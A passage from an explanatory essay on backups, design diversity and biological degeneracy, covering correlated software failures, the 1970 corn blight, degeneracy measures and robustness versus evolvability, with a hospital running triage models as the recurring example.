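Even a small β matters when the copies are reliable. If only 1% of failures had a common cause, two copies would be down together about twice as often as if they failed independently.

For a hospital that already has two copies of a triage model, the table supports replacing one of them instead of buying a third. A third copy would reduce joint downtime by about 42 minutes a year. If replacing the second copy with an equally reliable model from another company cut β from 0.1 to 0.02, joint downtime would fall from 9.5 hours a year to 2.6.

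Estimating β is hard because failures that hit every copy are rare, and an operator may have few or none to count. The 0.02 above is therefore an assumption. The model also doesn't explain why two systems designed by different people would fail together.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers tried to avoid shared design faults with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and the system takes the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that keeping the teams from communicating generally isn't enough to make their programs fail independently.

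Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose we pick a program at random from all those that teams might write for a given task, and let θ(x) be the chance that it fails on input x. The failure probability of a typical program is then p = E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs that occur in use.

Now pick two programs separately. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and the choice of one has no effect on the choice of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

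P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another. If the programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be p² alone. Since a variance can't be negative, two separately written programs fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard.

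Suppose several teams write triage programs. Each program has a 50% chance of being wrong on the hardest 2% of cases and is always right on the rest, so on average it is wrong on 1% of cases. If the programs' errors were independent, two programs would both be wrong on 1% × 1% = 0.01% of cases. They are actually both wrong on 2% × 50% × 50% = 0.5% of cases, which is fifty times as many. This is true even if the teams worked in complete isolation, because when one program is wrong, the case must be a hard one, and the other program then has a 50% chance of being wrong too.

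Writing the second program separately still halves the joint failures, since two copies of the same program would be wrong together on 1% of cases. If the two programs failed independently, it would remove 99% of those joint failures.

Even the halving happens only when one right answer is enough. This is true of some nuclear reactors, where either of two protection systems can trigger a shutdown, and of a hospital that treats a case as an emergency if either program flags it, provided its main concern is to avoid missing emergencies. A majority vote among three of these programs would not help, because voting helps only if each program is right more than half the time, and on hard cases these are right exactly half the time. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which 60% of programs fail on the hard inputs, so adding voters makes the result worse, though they think this is unlikely in practice.

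They also calculated how many more programs a designer might need for a very reliable system when some inputs are harder than others. In their example, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and a typical program fails on two inputs in 10,000. Five programs with a majority vote would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but under their model it takes seventeen. They chose these difficulty levels for illustration, because nobody had measured them at the time.

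The result is also an average over all the pairs that teams might produce. Any particular pair might share none of its failures or nearly all of them, so a hospital can't use the formula to predict how its own two models will behave.

### Making backups different on purpose

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the teams work under the same conditions, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. A manager can change that by requiring the teams to use, say, different programming languages or different kinds of test. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ₁ or θ₂, and its own average failure probability, p₁ or p₂. The same reasoning as before gives

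P(both fail) = E[θ₁θ₂] = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance, Cov(θ₁, θ₂), is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. This is the main formal argument for diversity, because it means a backup that is good at what the main system is bad at can protect better than an independent one.

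The triage example shows how different the methods would have to be. Suppose each method has its own 2% of hard cases, on which its programs are wrong half the time. What matters is how far the two sets of hard cases overlap:

| Share of one method's hard cases that are also hard for the other | Cases on which both programs are wrong |
|---|---|
| All | 0.5% |
| Half | 0.25% |
| One in fifty | 0.01%, the same as independence |
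| None | 0% |

The methods must share fewer than one in fifty of their hard cases for their programs to fail together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming such negative covariance for a real system, and suggested that it might turn out to be little more than a mathematical curiosity. Using different methods can still help without it. If the methods share half of their hard cases, a program from each will be wrong together half as often as two programs from the same method.

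Using both methods is on average at least as good as picking one at random and using it for both programs. This is because (θ₁ − θ₂)² can't be negative, so E[θ₁θ₂] is never more than the average of E[θ₁²] and E[θ₂²]. Littlewood and Miller also showed that if a system needs only one working program, it is best to spread equally good methods as evenly as possible. With five programs and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

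These results have limits, because a different method can simply be worse. Suppose programs from a good method are wrong on 10% of hard cases, and programs from a poorer one are wrong on 30% of the same cases. If the programs fail independently, two from the good method are both wrong on 1% of these cases, while one from each method are both wrong on 3%. The poorer method may well have different weaknesses elsewhere, but that difference doesn't help on these cases.

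Diversity can also backfire under majority voting. Suppose 3% of cases are hard and fall into three equal groups. Each of three programs gets a different group right and the other two wrong, so each is wrong on 2% of cases. On every hard case two of the three are wrong, so the majority is wrong on all 3%, and the hospital would do better with three copies of any one program. Somebody who knew which program to trust on each case would never make a mistake, but in a vote the two wrong programs outvote the right one. A hospital that buys different models therefore also has to decide what to do when they disagree.

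Aircraft makers have reached different conclusions about deliberate diversity in software. Airbus used it in the flight controls of the A320. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. The Ariane 5 failure began with such a mistake, since the specification left out the rocket's own flight path.

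### The corn blight of 1970

Farmers have had the same problem with crops. In 1970, southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15% of the US corn crop at a cost of $1 billion (Bruns 2017, *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*). Some estimates put the loss as high as 25%.

The cause was a gene that had saved seed companies a lot of work. To produce hybrid seed, they have to stop some of the plants from releasing pollen, which had meant pulling off the tassels by hand. Breeders then began to use plants with this gene, which is in the cytoplasm (the part of the cell outside the nucleus) and makes the pollen useless. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) explains that the gene also made plants more susceptible to one race of the fungus, which nobody knew when breeders adopted it. In favorable weather, the fungus spread across millions of acres and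 many varieties of corn.

In the spring of 1970, before the epidemic, the plant pathologist Art Hooker warned that American corn hybrids came from many different inbred lines but had essentially uniform cytoplasm. Shike's *When the Corn Died* quotes the warning and also tells the story of Terry Williams, who had just started work at the seed company Pioneer. Williams remembers that about 80% of US seed contained the gene. Pioneer had a new hybrid without it, and Williams gave his father enough seed for 15 acres in Indiana. The field looked so healthy that farmers drove there to find out what he had done differently.

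So counting the varieties would have been misleading, because they differed in many ways but not in the one that made them vulnerable to the fungus. American chestnut trees are a more extreme example. The species was genetically diverse, yet another fungus nearly wiped it out because the trees shared a susceptibility to it. The National Research Council calls such cases unusual and says epidemics more often strike crops whose varieties are genetically similar.

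*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful technology, not a grievous error by breeders, and notes that it lasted only one year. That is a fair defence of the breeders' original choice, since nobody knew then that the gene made corn more susceptible. They might have had some warning later, because Bruns dates the discovery of the new race of the fungus to 1961, in the Philippines, eight years before it appeared in the Corn Belt. The case for diversity still holds, because diversity protects against weaknesses that nobody has noticed yet. The quick recovery also depended on diversity, since it required lines of corn without the gene. By Shike's account, seed companies had enough resistant and partly resistant seed in stock to plant about half of the 1971 crop, and they went back to removing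 tassels by hand.

### Response diversity

The corn lacked what ecologists call response diversity, which means that species doing the same job in an ecosystem react differently to the same stress. Suppose two species of bee pollinate an orchard, and one flies in great heat but not in the cold, while the other flies in the cold but not in great heat. Together they pollinate the orchard in both cold and hot springs. Five species that all stay in their nests on cold days would leave the orchard unpollinated in a cold spring, however different they looked.

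Response diversity is the biological counterpart of Littlewood and Miller's negative covariance, because the conditions that are hard for one species are easy for another. It differs from degeneracy, which requires the parts to do different jobs in other circumstances, so two bee species could always do exactly the same work and still have response diversity.

Farmers can create this diversity on purpose by sowing a blend of cultivated varieties in one field. The National Research Council notes that a blend can slow a disease and prevent an epidemic, provided that some of the varieties have genes that resist the disease. A blend of equally susceptible varieties would be no better than a single one.

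For the hospital, this means choosing a backup according to the failures it wants to guard against. A second model in a different company's data centre helps during a supplier's outage, even if it makes the same medical judgements as the first. A model that recognises heart attacks the first one misses is useful even if it runs on the same machines.

### Different origins and different weaknesses

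The case for diversity assumes that systems with different origins have different weaknesses. Littlewood and colleagues separate this assumption into steps. People work differently, so they produce different programs, and the hope is that different programs fail on different inputs. Only the difference in failures protects anyone, yet a buyer usually sees only that different people built the systems. The hospital knows that two companies trained its two models, but not whether the companies used similar data or whether the same patients are hard for both models.

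The assumption is plausible, but it can fail even when the origins look very different. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs that AI systems from several companies had written from one specification. They found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, but would have expected about 115 if the programs had failed independently. The hospital only needs to know how often one of its models gets a patient wrong when the other does, and it can't learn that from the models' countries, companies or names.

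## The case for degeneracy: different parts with overlapping functions

A backup model from a second company does nothing useful on most days. In organisms, the backup is often a part that already has another function. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001) that this overlap in function between different parts, known as degeneracy, exists at every level of biology, from genes and cells to whole populations. They also argued that it is both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it.

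In immunology, Edelman's own field, many different antibodies can bind to the same virus, and each antibody can bind to several different targets. If the body loses one kind of antibody, others that were already useful against other targets can still bind to the virus. Similarly, different groups of neurons in the brain can produce the same movement, so one group can sometimes take over when an injury damages another.

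In a gene knockout, researchers disable one gene and look for what goes wrong. Edelman and Gally were impressed that many knockouts seemed to have no effect. Researchers had even disabled genes they expected to be important and got animals that looked normal. If every gene had a job that nothing else could do, most knockouts would cause visible harm.

When a mouse lacks a gene but looks normal, something else may be doing the gene's work. It could be a duplicate of the gene, which would be redundancy, or a different gene or pathway, which would be degeneracy. The mouse's normal appearance doesn't show which of these is true, or even that a backup exists, since a laboratory mouse is warm and well fed and may never need what the gene provides.

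### When biological parts can replace each other

The genetic code is the best-known example of degeneracy. Cells build proteins from 20 amino acids, and each group of three letters in a gene, called a codon, stands for one amino acid or for "stop". There are 64 codons, so most amino acids have several. Alanine has four (GCT, GCC, GCA and GCG), so a copying error in the third letter still gives alanine. Methionine has only ATG, so any error in that codon replaces methionine with something else.

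Codons for the same amino acid are interchangeable only in good conditions. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, cite research showing that when bacteria run short of an amino acid, genes that use some of its codons still produce plenty of protein, while genes that use its other codons produce very little. Codons also fit the stricter definition of degeneracy only loosely, because a codon has no second function.

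Yeast adhesins, proteins on the cell surface that help yeast cells stick to each other, mate and grow into the material they live on, are a better example of degeneracy. Each adhesin usually has its own role, but Whitacre and Bender note that they can do each other's jobs when the cell makes more of them than usual. A cell that loses one adhesin could therefore be in trouble if it has the gene for a good substitute but isn't making enough of that protein.

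Cells can break down glucose through glycolysis, which mainly provides energy, or through the pentose phosphate pathway. The second pathway provides material for DNA and a molecule called NADPH, which cells need to make fats and limit chemical damage. Whitacre points out that the pathways can replace each other if necessary, although their overall effects differ.

How well glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway can substitute for each other depends on what has failed. The pentose phosphate pathway branches off near the start of glycolysis and rejoins it a few steps later. If a glycolysis enzyme between those two points is missing, some bacteria can route their glucose through the pentose phosphate pathway and keep growing, though more slowly. If an enzyme after the rejoining point is missing, this detour doesn't help, because both routes lead to the same blocked step. Glycolysis also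 can't make NADPH, as the pentose phosphate pathway does, so people who inherit a weak version of that pathway's first enzyme can lose red blood cells after eating broad beans, even though glycolysis in those cells works normally.

### Measuring degeneracy

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, proposed a way to tell degeneracy from redundancy in a system whose parts nobody fully understands. Their method compares how much the parts affect the system's output individually and in groups.

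Their method uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and two fair coins have two. The mutual information between X and an output O is

MI(X; O) = H(X) + H(O) − H(X, O),

where H(X, O) is the entropy of the two together. It measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about O. Suppose a coin toss sets a light switch to up or down, and the switch controls a lamp. The switch and the lamp each have one bit of entropy. Together they also have only one, because the lamp is always on when the switch is up and off when it is down. Their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

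Mutual information doesn't show which of two things affects the other. To find out, researchers add random noise to a chosen group of parts, leave the rest alone, and measure the mutual information between that group and the output. They repeat this for groups of every size. If the system has n parts, then

Redundancy = (sum of MI for each part alone) − (MI for all n parts together)

Degeneracy = Σ [(average MI for groups of k parts) − (k/n) × (MI for all n parts together)], summed over k from 1 to n.

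Redundancy is high when the parts' separate effects add up to much more than their joint effect, because the parts duplicate each other. Degeneracy is high when groups of parts have more than their proportional share of the whole system's effect.

Three switches can illustrate both. In the first arrangement, each switch has its own lamp. In the second, any of the three can turn the same lamp on or off, like switches on different floors of a staircase. In the third, there are three lamps, A, B and C. One switch controls A and B, another B and C, and the last A and C.

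| Arrangement | MI, one switch | MI, two switches | MI, all three | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp for each switch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One lamp for all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A different pair of lamps for each switch | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the arrangement with pairs, no two switches are the same, but two together can do the work of a broken third. If the switch for A and C fails, pressing the other two changes A and C, while B changes twice and ends up as it was.

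With three parts, the copies and the overlapping switches have the same degeneracy score and differ only in redundancy. In larger systems, they differ on both measures. If six switches all control one lamp, redundancy is 5 and degeneracy is 2.5. If the six control three lamps, with one switch for each lamp and one for each pair of lamps, redundancy falls to 3 and degeneracy rises to 4.3. Tononi and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated neural networks. Degeneracy was low when each part affected the output independently or when the parts repeated each other. It was high when the parts could affect the output in similar ways but also had effects of their own.

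The measure is hard to use on real systems. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) point out in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* that a system with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ possible groups. They also object that the redundancy score is a single number that doesn't identify the redundant parts. They instead remove as many connections from a network as possible without changing which parts can influence which others, and use the share removed as the score. This works for networks with thousands of parts and shows which connections are spare, but it measures only redundancy.

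Kocaoglu and Alexander found another problem when they tried the degeneracy measure on simulated networks of ten genes. The more connections they cut, the more degenerate the networks appeared. Genes without connections never changed, and the measure couldn't distinguish an output that is stable because it has good backups from one that is stable because nothing can affect it. When they gave every gene a 5% chance of switching at random, cutting connections lowered the score, as it should.

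### Networked buffering

*Networked buffering* proposes that parts with overlapping functions can also help parts whose functions they don't share, through a chain of reassignments. If some agents can do job X or Y, and others can do Y or Z, a surplus at X can relieve a shortage at Z because agents moving from X to Y free others to move from Y to Z.

A hospital's staff could work like this. Suppose it has 40 people and four jobs (clinics, wards, triage and discharging patients), and each job needs ten people. Everyone can do two jobs, but the hospital can train them in different combinations:

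| Jobs each person can do | Redundant staff | Degenerate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics or wards | 20 | 10 |
| Wards or triage | 0 | 10 |
| Triage or discharge | 20 | 10 |
| Discharge or clinics | 0 | 10 |

Total capability is the same, since in both cases 20 people can do each job. But if triage suddenly needs 15 people and the clinics need only five, the redundant staff can't adapt. Triage and discharge together now need 25 people and only 20 can do either job, while five people from the clinics have nothing to do.

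The degenerate staff can cover every job if five people move from the clinics to the wards and five who were already on the wards move to triage. This works even though nobody in the hospital can do both clinics and triage.

Overlap also makes spare staff go further. Suppose the hospital wants to be able to add five people to any one job without leaving the others short. It needs ten spare people if staff are redundant, five in each group, but only five in all if staff are degenerate, because a chain of moves can pass the surplus on to whichever job is short. But chains only redistribute people, so they don't help if every job gets busier at once, or if triage needs more than the 20 people who can do it.

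### The simulation

Whitacre and Bender tested the idea on simulated cells, in a model they built mainly to study how robustness affects evolution. Each protein could bind to at most two kinds of target and had a fixed amount of binding to divide between them. The environment determined how many targets of each kind there were, and a cell lost fitness if it had too little binding for them. In the redundant cells, the proteins came in groups that could bind to the same kinds of target, while in the degenerate cells, the kinds of target that different proteins could bind to overlapped only partly. The proteins' total capabilities were the same in both types of cell.

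They then deleted genes or changed the number of targets, and let the proteins adjust. Each protein in turn made small changes in how it divided its binding, and changes were kept if they suited the cell's needs. Degenerate cells coped better than redundant ones when the environment changed, and their advantage grew with the size of the change. They also survived more combinations of gene deletions, and this advantage grew with the number of proteins in the system.

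To test whether chains were responsible, *Networked buffering* repeated the deletions but let only proteins that shared a function with the missing ones adjust, which ruled out longer chains. The degenerate cells then did no better than the redundant ones. Roughly half of the degenerate cells' robustness had come from the wider adjustments, which were mostly small changes in many proteins and so were easy to miss.

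In this model, a different part that could do the same job was no more useful than a copy, and the whole advantage came from the chains. The model left out the usual reason for preferring different parts, which is that copies share weaknesses. Its deletions disabled individual genes, and it had no design faults that could stop a whole group of identical proteins at once. With such faults, the redundant cells would probably have done worse.

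### Duplicate genes and distributed compensation

Real organisms also seem to get much of their protection from parts that aren't copies of each other. *Networked buffering* cites the biologist Andreas Wagner's estimate that more than half of genes' robustness to mutation comes from the combined action of different parts of the system rather than from duplicate genes. Kitami and Nadeau (2002) likewise concluded that biochemical networks protect human and mouse metabolism more than gene duplication does.

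Duplicates still matter. In *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations*, Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues (2003) estimated that a duplicate compensated for the lost gene in at least a quarter of yeast gene deletions that had no visible effect.

The comparison between the simulation's "roughly half" and Wagner's "more than half" is weak because distributed compensation includes any response that spreads through a system, and degeneracy is only one possible cause. For example, a chemical pathway that normally runs well below its capacity can make up for a loss without any part taking on a new function. Whitacre accepts that degeneracy keeps many traits stable, but says that its total contribution is unknown.

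The line between duplicates and degeneracy is also blurred. Over many generations, a duplicated gene can take on a different job but still be able to replace the original in some conditions. People will credit the protection it gives to redundancy if they count it as a duplicate, or to degeneracy if they look at its present functions.

### Can real systems use these chains?

The simulation is very abstract. It assumes that the proteins' contributions simply add up, that each contribution has an equal effect, and that the cell already tends towards a suitable state. Whitacre and Bender reply that they needed a simple model to separate redundancy from degeneracy cleanly, and that many real proteins act as building blocks with different jobs at different times. The main results also held when they changed the size of the system and the number of functions per protein.

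This defence is reasonable if the model is only meant to show that chains can work. But the model is a poor guide to how large the benefit would be elsewhere, partly because substitutes in real organisations are often worse at the job than the people they replace. In the hospital example, ten people have to change jobs to fill five places in triage. If each does the new job only 80% as well as the person who usually does it, the wards and triage are each short by one person's work, which is still much better than leaving triage short by five people.

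Chains also take time. *Networked buffering* argues that they need no central planner as long as each agent takes on unfinished work it can do, but that the agents must respond quickly compared with the disturbance. A hospital might manage this in a flu epidemic that builds over a week. It would be much harder after a sudden accident, when staff would have to hand over their ward patients before they could start in triage. It would be impossible in a failure as fast as the Spanish blackout.

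Organisms show that flexibility and efficiency can go together. Managers might also object that flexibility is expensive, because backups sit idle and varied options take effort to manage. Whitacre and Bender (2011) reply in *Pervasive Flexibility in Living Technologies through Degeneracy Based Design* that organisms can't waste much either, since they compete for scarce resources, yet even the most complex species can evolve quickly. However, evolution had a very long time to find such arrangements, and most attempts failed.

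Their argument about idle backups is stronger, because it doesn't depend on biology. If two jobs each come up half the time, a person who can do only one of them is busy half the time. A person who can do both is busy 75% of the time if the jobs come up independently, and always busy if one comes up exactly when the other doesn't. But if the jobs always come up together, the second skill doesn't reduce idle time, and one job has to wait. So overlap is most useful between jobs that come up at different times. It would help little in a flu epidemic that fills the wards and the triage line together.

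The most serious drawback of degeneracy may be that it makes a system harder to understand. *Networked buffering* concedes that redundancy is more transparent, offers economies of scale, and works well in predictable conditions. The paper recommends degeneracy for conditions that are hard to predict, which is also when a manager most needs to know what the system can do.

Neuroscientists already face the problem that similar behavior can hide different internal workings. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) describes two simulated networks of neurons that produce almost the same rhythm with very different internal properties. A drug that blocks one electric current might weaken the rhythm in one animal and do nothing in another, so the average effect across animals would describe neither. The hidden differences can also matter under stress. In experiments on real animals, a similar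 rhythm stayed stable in some as the temperature rose, but not in others.

Bernard adds that some parts are indispensable even in a highly degenerate system. Testing parts one at a time can identify these, but it can also make the others look less important than they are. A hospital that sent a different employee home each day might find that nobody was missed, because colleagues covered the work in small ways that no manager noticed. If it then cut ten jobs at once, it might lose the people who had been covering for each other.

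## Whether degeneracy also helps a system to change

Robustness preserves existing functions, but organisms also need new ones when their surroundings change. In biology, evolvability is the capacity to produce new, heritable and useful variants. Whitacre and Bender argue that degeneracy provides both robustness and evolvability, while identical copies provide only robustness.

Living things are robust, yet they have produced new forms for more than three billion years. This is puzzling because robustness seems to limit change. New traits come from mutations, which are random changes in genes, and most mutations in a robust organism have no visible effect. That leaves little variation for natural selection to act on.

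### Neutral networks

The usual answer starts from the fact that many genotypes (genetic make-ups) can produce the same phenotype (set of traits). If single mutations link these genotypes, they form a neutral network, and a population can move through it one mutation at a time without changing its phenotype.

The genetic code contains a small example. The four codons for alanine differ only in their third letter, so they form a neutral network. One mutation can turn the alanine codon GCT into a codon for aspartate (GAT), but not into one for glutamate (GAA or GAG). Another alanine codon, GCA, can become a codon for glutamate in one mutation, but not one for aspartate. A mutation from GCT to GCA therefore leaves the protein unchanged but changes which amino acids the next mutation can produce. The six codons for serine do not form a single network, because four start with TC and two with AG,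 and getting from one group to the other takes two mutations, with a different amino acid in between.

In *Robustness and evolvability*, Wagner (2007) tested this idea on RNA, a chain-like molecule that folds into a shape. The genotype was a sequence of 30 letters, and the phenotype was the shape a computer predicted for it. More robust sequences tended to have fewer different shapes one mutation away (correlation −0.64), but more robust shapes tended to be more evolvable (correlation 0.55). Robust shapes tend to have much larger neutral networks, and sequences in different parts of a network mostly have different new shapes nearby.

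The positive correlation comes partly from Wagner's method. He could not search whole neutral networks, so he counted the new shapes near 100 sequences and multiplied the count by how common the original shape was. Common shapes are also more robust, so multiplying by how common they are raises the correlation.

His simulated populations are better evidence because he counted their accessible shapes directly. He started each population with 500 identical sequences, changed one letter of every sequence in each generation, and replaced those that lost the original shape. After ten generations, populations with a robust shape had an average of 2,118 new shapes one mutation away, compared with 874 for populations with a fragile shape. Mutations had eliminated fewer members of the robust populations, so those populations had become more varied.

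### Networks of genes

Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007), in *Innovation and robustness in complex regulatory gene networks*, found a similar pattern in a model of the genes that guide an embryo's development. Each gene i has a state Sᵢ, which is +1 if the gene is on and −1 if it is off. A number wᵢⱼ describes the effect of gene j on gene i, and is positive if j activates i, negative if j represses it, and zero if j has no effect. At each step, the new state is

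Sᵢ(next) = sign(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Sⱼ(now)).

The genotype is the full set of effects, and the phenotype is the pattern of on and off genes that the network settles into. Two genotypes are neighbours if they differ in one interaction.

Most or all of the genotypes with a given phenotype formed one far-reaching neutral network. Two random genotypes with the same phenotype were on average more than 0.8 apart, on a scale from 0 (identical wiring) to 1 (completely different wiring). In a sample of 3,000 genotypes, the more robust ones again had fewer new phenotypes nearby (correlation −0.55).

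But which new phenotypes a genotype could reach depended on its position in the neutral network. For two genotypes only 0.06 apart, 34% of the new phenotypes within two mutations were near one of them but not the other. For random pairs, and within three mutations, the figure was 73%. Ciliberti and colleagues concluded that a neutral network has to be connected and widely spread. A population can't move between isolated genotypes, and moving between genotypes that are all close together brings few new phenotypes within reach.

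The model leaves out gene networks that never settle into a fixed pattern. Pinho, Borenstein and Feldman (2012) found in *Most Networks in Wagner's Model Are Cycling* that random networks in models of this kind cycle more often than they settle, so the result applies to a selected minority of networks.

### How much robustness is best

We can tell from a large neutral network what a population could eventually reach, but not how long that would take. Draghi, Parsons and colleagues calculated this time for a population of limited size in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (2010). In their model, a share q of mutations is neutral, and each genotype can reach K of P other phenotypes by a single mutation. The environment then changes, and one of the P phenotypes becomes the best.

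A neutral mutation has probability K/P of producing a genotype that is one mutation away from the best phenotype. When such a genotype mutates, it produces that phenotype with probability (1 − q)/K. Greater robustness therefore puts more individuals one mutation away from the best phenotype, but makes each of them less likely to reach it. With K = 5 and P = 100, one neutral mutation in 20 produces such a genotype. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 makes neutral mutations more common, but cuts the chance that a mutation in one of these genotypes produces the best phenotype from 10% to 2%.

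In this example, adaptation is fastest at an intermediate level of robustness. If every genotype can reach every phenotype (K = P), neutral mutations can't bring new phenotypes within reach, so more robustness always slows adaptation. For RNA sequences of 40 letters, Draghi and colleagues estimated that K is about 19 and P is more than 60,000, so some robustness should speed up adaptation there.

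### Identical parts and overlapping parts

Whitacre and Bender object that a large neutral network isn't enough, because how a system achieves its robustness also matters. They tested this on simulated redundant and degenerate cells like those in *Networked buffering*, again with equal total function. Each cell had 16 proteins and eight traits, with two traits per protein and four proteins per trait. The redundant cells had four groups of four identical proteins, while in the degenerate cells no two proteins served the same pair of traits.

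Each mutation deleted one gene, and the remaining proteins then adjusted. If the cell's fitness stayed within 5% of its original value, the new genotype joined the neutral network. If it didn't, the result counted as a phenotype within reach. Whitacre and Bender measured robustness as the share of single deletions that a cell tolerated, and evolvability as the number of different phenotypes one deletion beyond the neutral network. These are the results after 300,000 search steps, with 50 runs for each type of cell:

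| | Redundant cells | Degenerate cells |
|---|---|---|
| Single deletions tolerated at the start | 30% | 38% |
| Genotypes in the neutral network | 280 | 660 |
| Different phenotypes within reach | 90 | 1,900 |

Neither the size nor the spread of the neutral networks explains the difference. The degenerate cells' networks had about 2.4 times as many genotypes, but the cells could reach 21 times as many phenotypes. When networks of both types had 800 genotypes, the average shortest path between two genotypes was 12.4 mutations in the degenerate cells and 10.8 in the redundant ones.

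The degenerate cells were also more robust from the start, which could have explained some of their advantage. Whitacre and Bender therefore gave both types extra genes without giving the cells more to do. Both types became more robust and their neutral networks grew, but the redundant cells gained few new phenotypes while the degenerate cells gained a great many. This is their best evidence that robustness alone does not produce evolvability.

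The redundant cell is left with the same abilities whichever of four identical proteins it loses, so only the number of survivors in each group matters. Each of its four groups can have zero to four survivors, which gives 5⁴ = 625 possible combinations. The degenerate cell has 16 different proteins, so deletions can leave it with 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different sets. Some of its advantage in the simulation therefore follows from the definitions of redundancy and degeneracy.

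A bigger problem is that the new phenotypes all belonged to cells that had lost genes and could no longer meet the demands of their environment. Whitacre and Bender acknowledge that variety gives a system more ways to fail, and argue that it also creates opportunities. That is possible, but they did not test whether any of the 1,900 phenotypes would be useful in another environment. Wagner's RNA study is a reason for caution, because the robustness of the starting sequence made practically no difference to how many mutations a random search needed to reach a chosen target shape.

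The simulation is also simple in ways that affect the result. It follows one cell at a time, so it can't include the effects of population size and mutation rate that Draghi and colleagues found. And since mutations can only delete genes, identical genes can never become different. Whitacre and Bender chose this restriction because the degenerate cells started with more kinds of gene, and other mutations would have given them an obvious advantage. But the restriction rules out the main way a spare gene could become useful.

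### Laboratory tests

In 1970 the biologist Susumu Ohno proposed that spare genes are a source of new functions. Tomanek (2024) explains the idea's appeal in *Shining a light on Ohno's dilemma*. A gene can't take on a new task while still doing its old one, but with two copies, one can change while the other continues the old task.

Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, gave bacteria either one or two working copies of a gene for a glowing protein, then put them through five rounds of random mutation and selection for traits such as brighter green light. The first mutations stopped 73.7% of the single-copy variants from glowing, but only 59% of those with two copies. If the copies had broken independently, the second figure would have been about 55% (0.74²), so redundancy worked almost as well as it would have with independent failures.

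The extra robustness did not speed up adaptation. Relative to their starting brightness, the bacteria with two copies did not brighten faster than the others. After one round, one copy had already become inactive in 38% of the two-copy bacteria, and after four rounds this had happened in 81%.

This agrees with Whitacre and Bender's claim that copies give robustness without much evolvability, though perhaps for a different reason, which is that the spare copy didn't last. The populations with two copies did become more varied, both in their genes and in how brightly they glowed, because real copies can mutate in different ways.

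An unused gene can decay unnoticed, like a standby server that nobody tests. Genes with overlapping functions may last longer. *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans* describes a hypothesis that selection preserves a gene's backup function if it is closely tied to another function that only that gene performs. A mutation that destroyed the backup would then also damage a function the organism regularly uses.

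There is good laboratory evidence for neutral networks themselves. In *Robustness and innovation in synthetic genotype networks*, Santos-Moreno, Tasiudi and colleagues (2023) built more than twenty small gene circuits in bacteria. Many of these circuits made the bacteria glow green only at medium concentrations of a sugar. The researchers could move between quite different circuits that all behaved this way by changing one interaction, or its strength, at a time. In some of these circuits, one further change made the bacteria glow another colour instead.

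They also modelled all 1,873,152 circuits that their parts could form. Evolvability depended on particular patterns of wiring, not on the number of interactions, which supports the view that design matters. New phenotypes were easiest to reach when two genes repressed each other, but this pattern also made the existing phenotype less robust, so a feature that helps a system change can also make it more fragile.

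The broader claim that robustness helps evolution has both support and critics. *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus (2008)* reports that genetic robustness helped laboratory virus populations evolve heat tolerance. Draghi and colleagues reply that comparing strains of high and low robustness isn't enough, because the best level may lie in between. In *Why Phenotype Robustness Promotes Phenotype Evolvability*, Wei and Zhang (2017) prove that Wagner's positive relationship between phenotype robustness and evolvability holds on average when genotypes map to phenotypes at random.

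In real organisms, however, the map from genotype to phenotype is not random. Syrowatka concluded from two mathematical models in *Evolvability and Robustness A Paradox in Evolutionary Theory* that the relationship between robustness and evolvability depends on the mechanisms that link genotype to phenotype. The thesis includes a 2017 paper by Mayer and Hansen, subtitled "A paradox restored" in reply to Wagner's "a paradox resolved".

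None of these experiments compares identical parts with overlapping ones, so Whitacre and Bender's central result still rests on their simulation.

### What planners remove

Whitacre extends the argument to systems that people design. Planners usually give each component one job and remove overlaps, so that they can easily trace causes and effects. They then add identical spares for robustness. Following Edelman and Gally, Whitacre suggests that this approach may be why robust designed systems are often hard to adapt. He gives operating systems and bureaucracies as examples, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

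The comparison with evolution has a weakness, since engineers can redesign a system on purpose instead of waiting for a useful mutation, and this is easier when each part has one clear job. Whitacre's argument is stronger for changes that nobody planned for. A hospital that leaves all triage to a model and gives its nurses only ward work has clear responsibilities. But if it later needs a service that combines the two, it may have no staff left who have done both.

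## The case for a few well-made systems instead of many

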